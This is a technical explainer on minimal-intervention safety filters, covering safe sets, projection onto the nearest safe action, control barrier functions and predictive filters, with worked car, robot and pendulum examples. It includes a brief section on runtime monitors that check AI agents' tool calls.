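# Minimal-intervention safety filters and what counts as the smallest correction

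## What a safety filter is and why its corrections should be small

A safety filter checks each action that a controller, a person or a piece of software proposes before it is carried out. It lets the action through if it is safe and otherwise changes it, usually trying to change it as little as possible. Control engineers developed the idea for machines that can do serious damage, such as aircraft, cars and robot arms. Aerospace engineers tend to call it run time assurance, while researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, usually call it a shield. More recently, researchers have begun to use similar components to check the commands that AI systems issue to software.

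Some filters have been in service for years. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot blacked out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been in use on those jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

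### The safe set

A car heading straight for a wall is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* is whatever one needs to know about the system to predict what it does next: here the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The *action* is what the driver, or a driver-assistance system, can set at each moment: here the acceleration a, negative for braking, with brakes that manage at most 8 metres per second squared. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Drivers have one, even if nobody could write it down. The *dynamics* give the next state from the present state and action, s′ = f(s, a). If the system acts every half second, they are

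d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a  and  v′ = v + 0.5a.

Hitting the wall is the violation. (A car that halts with its bumper just touching counts as safe, which keeps the sums clean.)

A state can be unsafe before any collision happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is going to. With the brakes above, it would need about 125 metres to stop. The stopping distance is v²/16, so a driver at distance d from the wall can still avoid it only if v² ≤ 16d. That allows about 64 kilometres per hour at 20 metres and about 11 at two feet. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can still avoid a violation forever, or until the task ends. It is smaller than the set of states that are not yet violations, because it excludes those from which a violation can no longer be avoided.

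*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives a similar example from driving. If a driver's steering fails to match a bend for a fraction of a second, the car is still on the road, but it may already be too late to keep it there by steering.

School algebra is enough to find the safe set for a car and a wall, but for most real machines nobody can compute it exactly. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) puts the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables. Engineers therefore use a smaller set inside the true one, which restricts the machine more but doesn't make it less safe. If the set is too small, the machine becomes useless, like a robot that stays safe by never moving.

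### Safe actions, and why they are enough

Write Ω for the safe set. The *safe action set* in state s contains the actions that keep the system inside it:

A(s) = { a : f(s, a) is in Ω }.

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 17 metres per second. This state is safe because 17² = 289 is less than 16 × 20 = 320. The driver proposes to coast, a = 0. Half a second later, the car would be 11.5 metres from the wall but need about 18 metres to stop. Coasting is therefore an unsafe action, even though the car doesn't hit the wall within the step. Substituting the dynamics into v′² ≤ 16d′ and solving for a gives a ≤ −6, so the safe action set is braking at 6 to 8 metres per second squared. Braking at exactly 6 leaves the car 12.25 metres from the wall at 14 metres per second, which is on the edge of the safe set because 14² = 196 = 16 × 12.25.

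A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. Choosing only safe actions makes Ω forward invariant, which follows by induction. The system starts in Ω. If it is in Ω at step k, the executed action belongs to A(s) for that state, so by the definition of A the state at step k + 1 is also in Ω. There is always a safe action to execute, because A(s) is nonempty for every state in Ω. From any such state, some policy avoids a violation forever. After that policy's first action, the rest of the policy still avoids a violation from the resulting state, so that state is in Ω and the first action is safe.

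Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for tasks of fixed length. They also distinguish safe actions from those that a checking procedure can verify as safe, which matters in practice. The procedure may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. The induction then applies to the verifiable actions, provided the system starts in a state where at least one exists.

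The proof holds regardless of who proposes the actions, but it requires f to be accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 8, the guarantee no longer holds. The car 20 metres out at 17 metres per second then needs almost 29 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time, yet its state still passes the test v² ≤ 16d.

### The three parts of a filter

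Hsu and colleagues divide every filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The *fallback policy* is a controller whose only aim is to keep or restore safety, for example by braking fully. The *monitor* scores a proposed action, and may pass it only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe from wherever the action leads. The *intervention rule* determines what the system executes. Its only requirement is that the executed action must pass the monitor whenever the fallback's own action would. From these definitions, they prove that a system that starts in a state where the fallback's action passes will stay safe, whatever policy proposes its actions. The filter has to keep the fallback available but doesn't have to run it.

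In Auto GCAS the monitor compares a projected recovery path with stored terrain data, the fallback is the roll and pull-up, and the intervention rule is a switch: either the pilot flies or the recovery manoeuvre does. The main alternative to a switch is to search the safe actions for the one most like the proposal. In the general form that Krasowski and colleagues give, the filter receives a proposed action a and executes the action â that solves

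minimise dist(a, â)  subject to  â being in A(s),

where dist is any rule that assigns a distance to a pair of actions. In the coasting example a switch brakes at 8 and the minimisation brakes at 6. The usual choice of distance, which *FAITH* (2026) also adopts, is the squared length of the difference between the two actions. With that choice and linear constraints the solution is a geometric projection, and control barrier functions supply constraints that tighten gradually as danger approaches. The formula has a gap as well. If the system has already left the safe set, no action satisfies the constraint, and the minimisation does not fall back on the least harmful one. It has no solution at all.

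### Seldom or small

In this literature, "minimal" can refer to when a filter acts or how much it changes the input, and authors shift between the two meanings. Singletary (2022) uses the first in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, describing a filter on a driver's throttle, brakes and steering as minimally invasive because it "only engages when absolutely necessary". Wabersich and colleagues use the second when they define an ideal filter, asking for the smallest total difference between the desired and the executed input. Hobbs and colleagues measure the two separately, using the time the recovery manoeuvre spends in control for the first and the size of the change for the second.

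A filter is *least restrictive* if it intervenes only when allowing the action would make a violation unavoidable. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), such a filter acts if and only if the proposed action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set at the next step. When that set cannot be computed, engineers can still compare filters by how often they leave the proposed action unchanged. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares them by their "filter-inactive set", the states in which a filter makes no change. It also identifies a common source of needless intervention, which is that many filters test whether the fallback manoeuvre would succeed and so may override a driver whose own course would have been safe.

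None of this determines what the filter should substitute when it acts. In the example above, braking at 8 and braking at 6 are both least restrictive, because both leave the driver alone until coasting becomes unsafe. Only braking at 6 is the *least deviation*, because it is closer to coasting.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared how drivers experienced two safety filters, using 83 people in a high-fidelity racing simulator. The first, a last-resort filter, gave the driver full freedom up to the boundary of the safe set and then took over completely. The second chose the safe action closest to the driver's input, under a constraint that begins to bind before the boundary. Drivers reported more agency, comfort and satisfaction with the second filter, and it was at least as robust. Because the filters differ in both the timing and the size of their corrections,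 the study cannot show which of these the drivers minded. The result is still evidence against treating "least restrictive" as a synonym for "least intrusive", at least when a human is driving.

The smallest correction can also mean the least severe one. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) ranks the possible responses of a monitor for robots that work alongside people by severity, and proves that the monitor always picks the least severe response its policy permits. The ranking doesn't depend on how far a response is from the proposed action. Different meanings of "smallest" can also conflict. The filter in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) accepts a larger correction now in order to correct less in total.

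### The case for the nearest safe action

Safety alone gives no reason to keep corrections small. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, point out that an assistant charged with avoiding collisions could cancel the driver's commands and keep the car stationary. They therefore penalise the size of the correction. The assistant then enforces constraints that hold whatever the destination, and the human keeps every decision about where to go, including goals made up on the spot, like pulling into a parking space. In tests on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated quadrotor, an assistant that had learned only to prevent crashes, with no information about the pilot's target, also made pilots much better at reaching it.

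The reasoning behind this, and behind most filters that minimise a distance, comes to an argument with three premises:

1. The proposed action reflects the decision-maker's goal.
2. The filter has information about the constraint and none about the goal.
3. The loss, as measured by that goal, grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one.

So the filter should execute the nearest safe action.

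Two of the premises, that proposals reflect a goal and that the filter has no better source on what the goal is, are enough to justify leaving safe proposals alone. Deciding how to correct an unsafe proposal also requires the premise about loss. Hsu and colleagues show that a least restrictive filter does not reduce the best achievable performance, because the best safe policy never proposes an action that the filter would change. This holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. The size of corrections therefore matters for decision-makers who are not already optimal, which includes every human driver and any controller likely to be put behind a filter.

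Each premise can be false. The proposal does not reflect the goal if it comes from an error, a malfunction or manipulation by a third party. The stick inputs of an unconscious pilot are a clear example. The filter does have information about the goal if, for example, it can read the destination from the car's navigation system. Loss does not grow with distance if a slight change to the proposal ruins a plan that a very different action would have served. This possibility underlies the warning in *FAITH* that minimising deviation at each instant does not optimise performance on the task.

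Even without these premises, there is a reason to keep interventions rare, because people switch off equipment that annoys them. Auto GCAS was built to prevent collisions, but its requirements ranked that third, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out how late an intervention had to come, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they were no longer comfortable. From the results, they counted an activation as nuisance-free if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery.

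### Agents, tokens and tool calls

A language model is a program that produces text one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A *language model agent* is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Most commands are *tool calls*, which consist of a tool's name and arguments. Examples are an instruction to a file manager to delete a particular folder, or to a shop's website to order two of some item.

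Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the control framework to agents that output text by treating the whole sequence of tokens as one action. A further step then converts that action into an effect on the world, so the text "steer left" becomes a turn of the wheel and a purchase becomes a lower bank balance. A violation might be a balance below the user's monthly cost of living. The monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule keep their roles. Pandya, Bland and colleagues stress that refusal, the standard response of existing guardrails, is not always a safe fallback, since an agent that declines to steer a fast car near an obstacle causes the crash by doing nothing. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) places the check at the point where the agent invokes a tool, and lets the monitor permit the action, narrow it, or pass it to a human. Narrowing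 looks like the counterpart of a small correction, but its size is harder to define because tool calls do not lie on a number line. Accelerations do, which is why braking at 6 is closer to coasting than braking at 8 is. Krasowski and colleagues caution that, for discrete actions, it may be impossible to define the suitable distance that their general formula needs.

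## Projection: moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one

Braking is a single number, so the nearest safe action for the coasting car was the gentlest braking that still worked. Most machines take several numbers, such as a torque for each joint of a robot arm, so a filter has to divide the correction among them. *Projection* does this by choosing the safe action with the smallest straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the original action. A different norm can give a different action.

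### One linear constraint

The simplest safe action set is a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a line or, in higher dimensions, of a flat surface. Let the vector g list how strongly each component of the action pushes towards danger, and let c be the maximum total push allowed. An action a is safe if g·a ≤ c, where g·a is the sum of the products of matching components.

Take g = (3, 4), c = 5 and the proposal a = (2, 1). Then g·a = 10, which is 5 too much. The fastest way to reduce g·a is to move straight against g. Since g has length 5, each unit of movement in that direction takes 5 off the total, so one unit is enough. The filter subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and executes (1.4, 0.2), for which 3 × 1.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 5. In general, the projection is

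a* = a − max(0, (g·a − c)/(g·g)) g.

Taking the maximum with zero leaves safe proposals unchanged. For an unsafe proposal a, no safe action is closer than the corrected one. Let b be any safe action. Since g·b ≤ c, g·(a − b) is at least g·a − c. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so b is at least (g·a − c)/|g| away from a. Only a move along g achieves that minimum, so the nearest safe action is unique.

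In the example, the projection changes both components, although changing either one would have been enough. Lowering only the second would take it to −0.25, a move of 1.25, while lowering only the first would require a move of 1.67. A projecting filter that controls both brakes and steering will therefore usually adjust both a little, even where a driver would have preferred it to only brake.

The formula fails when g is zero, meaning the action has no influence on the constraint. The condition then becomes 0 ≤ c, so either every action is safe or none is. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use the same projection in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* to keep a robot arm's tracking error shrinking. They show that the states with g = 0 generally form a surface, which the arm can easily cross. On that surface, the filter works only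 if the arm's own motion already meets the condition.

### Learning the constraint from data

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made this formula the last layer of a neural-network policy. The method was meant for systems such as data-centre cooling, where engineers have plenty of logs but no simple model. A year earlier, Pham and colleagues had put an optimisation solver in the same place, with constraints written by hand for a robot arm. Dalal and colleagues' *safety layer* used a learned constraint, which could be enforced with three lines of code.

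It starts from a *safety signal*, a measurable quantity such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. A small network reads the state and outputs the vector g, and the model's prediction is

next signal ≈ present signal + g·a.

The prediction stays at or below C when g·a ≤ C − present signal, and the actions that satisfy this inequality form a half-space. Dalal and colleagues trained the network once per task, on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and then ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the layer on top.

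In two of the four simulated tasks, the policy set the velocity of a ball, on a line or in a cube, to follow a target that jumped every two seconds. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall ended the episode. With the safety layer, no run violated a constraint in any task, over ten random seeds each. Without it, many episodes ended at a wall, and penalising the policy for coming near the walls did not bring violations to zero at any of the six margins tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target.

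That is a good record on four small tasks, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Training minimises the average squared error of the prediction, while safety depends on the error at the system's current state and action. Dalal and colleagues found that data from episodes that repeated one random action gave a more accurate model but a worse safety layer. The model also looks only one step ahead. A spaceship moving fast towards a wall can be unable to avoid it while its distance is still within the limit, so Dalal and colleagues moved the limits inwards, by a tenth of the box's width for the ball and a twentieth of the corridor's for the spaceship. The method doesn't provide a way to work out how large that margin must be. Krasowski and colleagues therefore list the safety layer among approaches with probabilistic guarantees at most, which may occasionally allow unsafe actions.

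A safety guarantee needs a bound on the model's error. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, derive one for linear systems with Gaussian noise, given known limits on the noise, the model's coefficients, and the range of states and actions. They tighten each constraint by the possible error and prove that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided some action satisfies the tightened constraints. With sufficiently varied data, the part of the margin that covers the model's error shrinks to zero, while the part that covers the noise remains. The guarantee applies to a single step, and adding up the risk over a hundred steps at δ = 0.01 gives only the trivial bound that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1.

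### Several constraints at once

With several linear constraints, the filter has to solve

minimise |â − a|²  subject to  gᵢ·â ≤ cᵢ for every i.

When the set of safe actions is an intersection of half-spaces, finding the one nearest to the proposed action is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. Barrier constraints, which limit how fast a system may approach danger, usually lead to one. The safe set is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so if it isn't empty, exactly one of its points is nearest to the proposed action.

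One shortcut is to look only at the constraints that the proposal violates and move to the nearest point where all of them hold exactly. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) calls this the violated-set correction and works out when it equals the true projection. The shortcut can fail in two ways, and a small addition to the earlier example produces both.

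If a₂ must also be at least 0.5, the shortcut fails for the proposal (2, 1) and the limit 3a₁ + 4a₂ ≤ 5. The proposal already meets the added requirement, so the shortcut ignores that requirement and returns (1.4, 0.2), where a₂ is too small. The nearest action that satisfies both limits is (1, 0.5).

If the new requirement is reversed, so that a₂ may be at most 0.5, the proposal violates both limits. Making both hold exactly gives (1, 0.5) again. This time the point is safe, but it is 1.12 from the proposal. The point (1.4, 0.2) also satisfies both limits and is closer, at a distance of 1.

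Goel's test distinguishes these cases. Any violated-set correction is a weighted sum of pushes, one against each violated gᵢ. It equals the projection exactly when the result satisfies every constraint and no weight is negative (assuming no violated gᵢ is a combination of the others). A negative weight means the shortcut has moved the action towards a limit it could have stayed further from. In the reversed example, the weights are 1/3 and −5/6. The shortcut always works if the gᵢ are mutually perpendicular. It also works if the proposal violates only one constraint and that constraint's g makes no obtuse angle with any of the others, because the correction then cannot push the action over another limit.

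If the test fails, Goel's filter tries the possible combinations of binding constraints, at most 56 for a two-dimensional action and ten constraints. In a simulation of a point mass passing two round obstacles, a negative weight made the test fail for a while. The filter still matched a standard solver to within a ten-millionth and took 17 microseconds per step on average, compared with 658 for the solver.

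The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues assumes that at most one constraint binds. It computes the multiplier (gᵢ·a − cᵢ)/(gᵢ·gᵢ) for each constraint and corrects only for the largest. In the reversed example the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.5, so the layer corrects for the second limit alone and returns (2, 0.5). This action violates the first limit, giving 8 where at most 5 is allowed, even though only one constraint binds at the true projection, as the method assumes. Rewriting the second limit as the equivalent 10a₂ ≤ 5 lowers its multiplier to 0.05, and the layer then finds the right answer. Whether the method works can therefore depend on the units used to write the constraint.

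### Finding a whole plan

All of this presupposes constraints that keep the system inside its safe set, which for most machines nobody can compute. A *predictive safety filter* avoids the computation by looking for proof, at every step, that a way out still exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search for a plan of N actions that minimises

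|a − a₀|  subject to  sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ),  no violation along the way, and  s_N in T.

Here a is the proposal, a₀ is the first action of the plan, and T is a region where the engineers know how to keep the system safe. For the car approaching a wall, T could be every state in which the car is stopped short of the wall. The filter executes a₀ and makes a new plan at the next step.

Only the first action has to resemble the proposal. The rest of the plan can be arbitrarily drastic, because the system will probably never carry it out. For example, a driver can go for an hour without stopping while always having a plan ready to come to a full stop.

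The plan has to be long enough to reach T. The car at 17 metres per second needs just over two seconds to stop, so a filter that plans one second ahead finds no plan for it, even though the car's state is safe. When Wabersich and colleagues compared practical filters on a simulated pendulum, the predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps changed the desired input least in total, and the same filter with a horizon of 2 changed it most. The longer horizon takes far more computation at each step.

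If the search fails, the system has already taken the first action of the last successful plan, and the remaining N − 1 actions still lead to T without a violation, if the model is right. The 2018 filter therefore searches again with a horizon one step shorter, for which a solution is known to exist, and shortens the horizon again after each further failure. If the system arrives in T, the controller for that region takes over. When T is a region in which the system can always remain, even the first failure is impossible in theory, since adding one more action to the old plan makes a valid new one of full length.

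For imperfect models, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints along the plan and confine the plan to conditions where the model's error is small. They tested the filter on a pendulum that had to learn to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The pendulum succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, with no violations, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learning policy without a filter broke the limits.

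### An obstacle dead ahead

Suppose a car is moving at a fixed speed towards a pillar, and every heading less than 10 degrees from straight ahead hits it. The safe headings are those at least 10 degrees to the left or right. This set is not convex, because the average of a safe left heading and a safe right heading can hit the pillar.

If a driver proposes to go straight ahead, there are two nearest safe headings, 10 degrees to the left and 10 degrees to the right. The filter steers 10 degrees right if the proposal is 0.1 degrees to the right, and 10 degrees left if it is 0.1 degrees to the left, so a 0.2-degree change in the proposal changes the action by 20 degrees. Projection onto a convex set cannot cause such a jump, because it never moves two actions further apart. Here, a trembling hand or a noisy sensor is enough to make the filter alternate between left and right, and the car's average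 heading is then straight at the pillar.

Changing how distance is measured cannot remove the jump. Any filter that leaves safe headings alone must return 10 degrees left when that is the proposal and 10 degrees right when that is the proposal. If its output changed smoothly between the two, it would have to pass through straight ahead, which is unsafe.

Allowing the car to brake does open a smooth path from left to right, but that path passes through stopping. Safety filters can also bring drones to a stop. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) turns a round obstacle into a single half-space of safe accelerations, so the nearest safe one is unique. The correction then points straight outwards from the obstacle's centre, so a drone flying exactly at the centre is pushed backwards but not sideways, and it stops in front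 of the obstacle with its goal on the other side. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (2026) reports a similar problem with one of the filters it compares, which could trap the system beside an obstacle. Its experiments use a looser version of that filter's constraint, which lets the system slide along the edge.

The other remedy is to give the filter memory. In *Hybrid Feedback Control Design for Non-Convex Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), a robot keeps going round an obstacle in the same direction for as long as it is avoiding it. This prevents the flipping, but the executed action is no longer always the nearest safe one. Even so, it surely interferes less with the driver who wavers by a tenth of a degree.

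Non-convex sets are also harder to search, so a filter may return the nearest safe action it found rather than the nearest one that exists. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) constrains the larger of two clearances, so keeping clear of one of the two battery terminals is enough. Its projection finds a correction near the command, though not necessarily the nearest, and holds the robot still if it finds none. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) samples candidate actions (200 in a block-stacking task) instead of searching exactly, and takes the closest one that passes the safety check. If none passes, it executes the typical action of a policy trained for safety alone.

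### When no action is safe

If the car is 20 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, staying in the safe set requires braking at almost 13 metres per second squared, but the brakes can manage only 8. The safe action set is therefore empty, and the projection has no solution. A gust of wind, a wrong model or two contradictory constraints can cause this in any filter, just when a sensible action is most needed.

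The usual repair is a *slack variable*, a number ξ ≥ 0 by which the filter may exceed a constraint, subject to a penalty. For the car, the safety condition v′² ≤ 16d′ becomes v′² ≤ 16d′ + ξ, and the filter minimises a² + ρξ, where a² is the squared distance from the driver's proposal to coast and ρ is the penalty per unit of slack. Here ξ is the square of the speed at which the car will hit the wall if it brakes fully from the next step on. Coasting for another half second gives ξ = 240 and an impact at about 56 kilometres per hour, while braking fully during that half second gives ξ = 80 and an impact at about 32 kilometres per hour.

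The filter's braking now depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.1 it brakes at barely 1 metre per second squared, because so small a ρ gives avoiding the collision less weight than following the driver's wish to coast. From about 0.89 upwards it brakes fully. If ρ is too low, the car can leave the safe set even when a safe action exists. The earlier car at 17 metres per second needed to brake at 6, but with ρ = 0.5 the filter brakes at only 4.2 and the car leaves the safe set. With ρ at 0.75 or more, the filter brakes at exactly 6.

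Wabersich and colleagues recommend an *exact penalty*, which is large enough to keep the slack ξ at zero whenever possible, so the filter behaves as if the constraint were hard. The penalty must include a term proportional to ξ. If it includes only the square of ξ, a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the filter will always allow a small violation to make the correction smaller.

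Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, describe a two-step way to avoid this trade-off. The filter first computes the smallest total slack that any plan needs from the current state, regardless of the proposed action. It then picks the action closest to the proposal among plans that use no more slack than that. For the car at 20 metres per second, the first step leaves only full braking, whatever the driver wants.

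Neither method guarantees that the system returns to safety, because minimizing the slack over one plan may lead to a state that needs just as much slack again. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints progressively along the plan and put a barrier condition on its last state. They prove that the required slack then decreases at each step, so a system that starts in a region around the safe set moves back towards it. This recovery is more useful for a vehicle that has drifted out of its lane than for one about to hit a wall.

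The car has one constraint, so its least harmful action is clear. With two constraints, such as minimum distances from a pedestrian and a parked van, the filter adds up the slacks, which are the amounts by which an action violates each constraint. The sum depends on how many centimetres too close to the van count as much as one centimetre too close to the pedestrian. The engineer who writes the constraints sets that rate, perhaps without noticing.

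## Control barrier functions: limiting how fast a system may approach danger

A *control barrier function* (CBF) can supply the constraints for a projection when nobody can compute the exact safe set. It is a function h of the state that measures how far the system is from danger, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. The limit hardly matters when the system is far from danger, but a system that is already close may approach only slowly. Engineers have used such filters on walking robots, a semi-trailer truck, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour, according to the survey by Wabersich and colleagues.

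### The barrier condition

The function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Most designers use a constant multiple of h, so α becomes a positive number and the condition reads dh/dt ≥ −αh. If α is 0.5 per second, h may fall at a rate of at most half its present value per second.

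To see why h stays non-negative, multiply it by e^(αt). The product rule gives

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh),

and the condition makes the bracket on the right zero or more. So e^(αt) h never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

For other choices of α, it is enough to check the edge of the set, where h = 0 and the condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0. Nagumo proved in 1942 that a system stays in the set if and only if this holds everywhere on the edge (provided the slope of h is not zero there). Nagumo's condition does not restrict how the system moves inside the set. Some earlier barrier methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so the system could never get closer to danger than it already was. The α term lets the system approach the edge but makes it slow down as it gets closer.

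The condition also brings the system back towards the edge of the set if a gust of wind or an error in the model pushes it out. Outside the set, h is negative, so −αh is positive and h has to rise.

### A quadratic program at every instant

For a broad class of machines, the action u enters the equations of motion linearly:

ds/dt = f₀(s) + B(s)u.

Here f₀(s) is the *drift*, meaning how the state would change if the action were zero, and B(s) converts the action into a rate of change. Let ∇h be the vector of slopes of h, one for each state variable. By the chain rule,

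dh/dt = ∇h·f₀(s) + ∇h·B(s)u.

Once the filter has measured the state, u is the only unknown in the barrier condition, which becomes a single linear inequality, g·u ≤ c, with g = −∇h·B(s) and c = ∇h·f₀(s) + αh. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space, and finding the one nearest to the proposed action is a quadratic program. With one barrier, the ordinary projection formula solves this program. Each further barrier adds one inequality.

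### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot on a track can set its velocity u directly, and there is a wall at x = 10 metres. Take h = 10 − x, the distance to the wall. Then dh/dt = −u, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ α(10 − x).

The robot starts at x = 0, and its proposed speed is always 2 metres per second. The filter begins to act where α(10 − x) falls to 2.

| α (per second) | Filter starts acting at | Speed limit at x = 9 | Time to reach x = 9 | Hardest braking |
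|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | x = 0 | 0.2 m/s | 11.5 s | 0.4 m/s² |
| 1 | x = 8 | 1 m/s | 4.7 s | 2 m/s² |
| 5 | x = 9.6 | 5 m/s | 4.5 s | 10 m/s² |

All three filters keep the robot off the wall, and each executes the permitted speed closest to the proposed one. Yet at x = 9 the corrections are 1.8, 1 and 0 metres per second. Each is the smallest correction that satisfies its filter's constraint, but the designer largely determined its size by choosing α, which sets that constraint.

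Ames and colleagues call the barrier condition "minimally restrictive" and support this description with a theorem. Under mild assumptions, if any controller can keep the system in a bounded set, then h satisfies the condition for some α. But a filter enforces one particular α, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this α rules out only unsafe actions. For example, this robot can stop instantly, so a speed of 1 at x = 9 is safe, but a filter with α = 0.2 forbids it.

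The choice of h also affects when the filter acts, even when the safe set stays the same. The function h = 1 − e^(−(10 − x)) is also positive before the wall and zero at it. With α = 1 it gives the rule u ≤ e^(10 − x) − 1, and the filter starts acting at about x = 8.9 instead of x = 8. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a larger safe set can make a filter less conservative, but that how often the filter intervenes also depends on the form of the barrier. The barrier can also affect where the filtered system comes to rest, according to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026).

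### Waiting for the last safe moment

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* gives a filter with no such early limit. For every state, a computer calculates V, the largest safety margin that any policy could preserve forever. The states where V is zero or more make up the largest possible safe set. The filter does nothing while V is positive. When V reaches zero, it replaces the proposed action with the one that raises V fastest.

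For a car travelling at 17 metres per second with brakes that can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, the reachability filter does not interfere until the wall is 18 metres away, then brakes fully. This filter is least restrictive, but once it acts, the proposed action no longer affects what the car does. A barrier filter acts sooner and keeps as much of the proposed action as its constraint allows.

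Wabersich and colleagues compared a barrier filter and a reachability filter, among others, on a pendulum that had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright while the desired input pushed it back and forth at full torque for six seconds. The reachability filter had the larger safe set, but it switched abruptly. The barrier filter, with α = 0.2, produced a smooth torque that jumped only when the desired torque did. Across all the filters they compared, those with the largest safe sets changed the desired input least in total, so a filter that acts gradually can still make a larger total correction if its safe set is small.

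Calculating V took about a minute for the pendulum, which has only two state variables. For systems small enough for this calculation, designers can combine the methods, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) does, by computing the safe set with reachability and then limiting how fast the system may approach its edge. This gives a large safe set without the sudden takeover.

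### When the action does not appear in dh/dt

Few machines can set their velocity directly. A driver, for example, controls acceleration. If h is the distance d to the wall, then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain acceleration, so the filter cannot change whether the barrier condition holds at that moment. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears, which is two here.

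The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. Define h₁ = dh/dt + α₁h, which here equals α₁d − v. Keeping h₁ non-negative keeps the speed below α₁d, the same rule that the robot on the track followed. Acceleration does appear in dh₁/dt, so the filter can enforce dh₁/dt ≥ −α₂h₁. Written out, this is

a ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

This *high-order* condition protects only systems that start with both h and h₁ at zero or above. It also does not account for the strength of the brakes. Suppose the car approaches from far away at 17 metres per second and its driver never brakes. With both gains at 1, the filter starts braking 34 metres from the wall and never brakes harder than 6.3 metres per second squared. With both gains at 2, it lets the car coast until the wall is 17 metres away, although the car needs 18 metres to stop. Within a fifth of a second, the condition requires more braking than the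 car can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution, and the car hits the wall.

In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) measured how often this happens. A simulated robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared crossed a room containing ten round obstacles in 100 trials per setting. With both gains at 1 or 2, it never collided at any tested speed limit from 1 to 5 metres per second. At gains of 3, it collided in about a third of trials once the speed limit was 2 or more, and at gains of 5 in about three quarters or more. A low gain is safer but keeps the robot away from obstacles it could safely pass.

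Kim also ran the test on a robot that sets its velocity directly and on an arm that sets its joint velocities directly. Neither collided at any gain, or under a crude filter that had no barrier and checked only that the next position was clear. Under a similar check, the robot with inertia collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials. A machine that can stop instantly is easy to keep safe, so success on one is weak evidence for a filter meant for cars. The robot on the track illustrates the role of α, but for the same reason it makes safety look easier than it is.

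### Finding a barrier that works

Kim separates candidate barriers from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is positive only in states with no current violation. A candidate is valid if, at every state in its set, some action within the machine's real limits satisfies the barrier condition. Distance to the wall is not a valid barrier for a car, because it can still be positive when the car can no longer stop in time.

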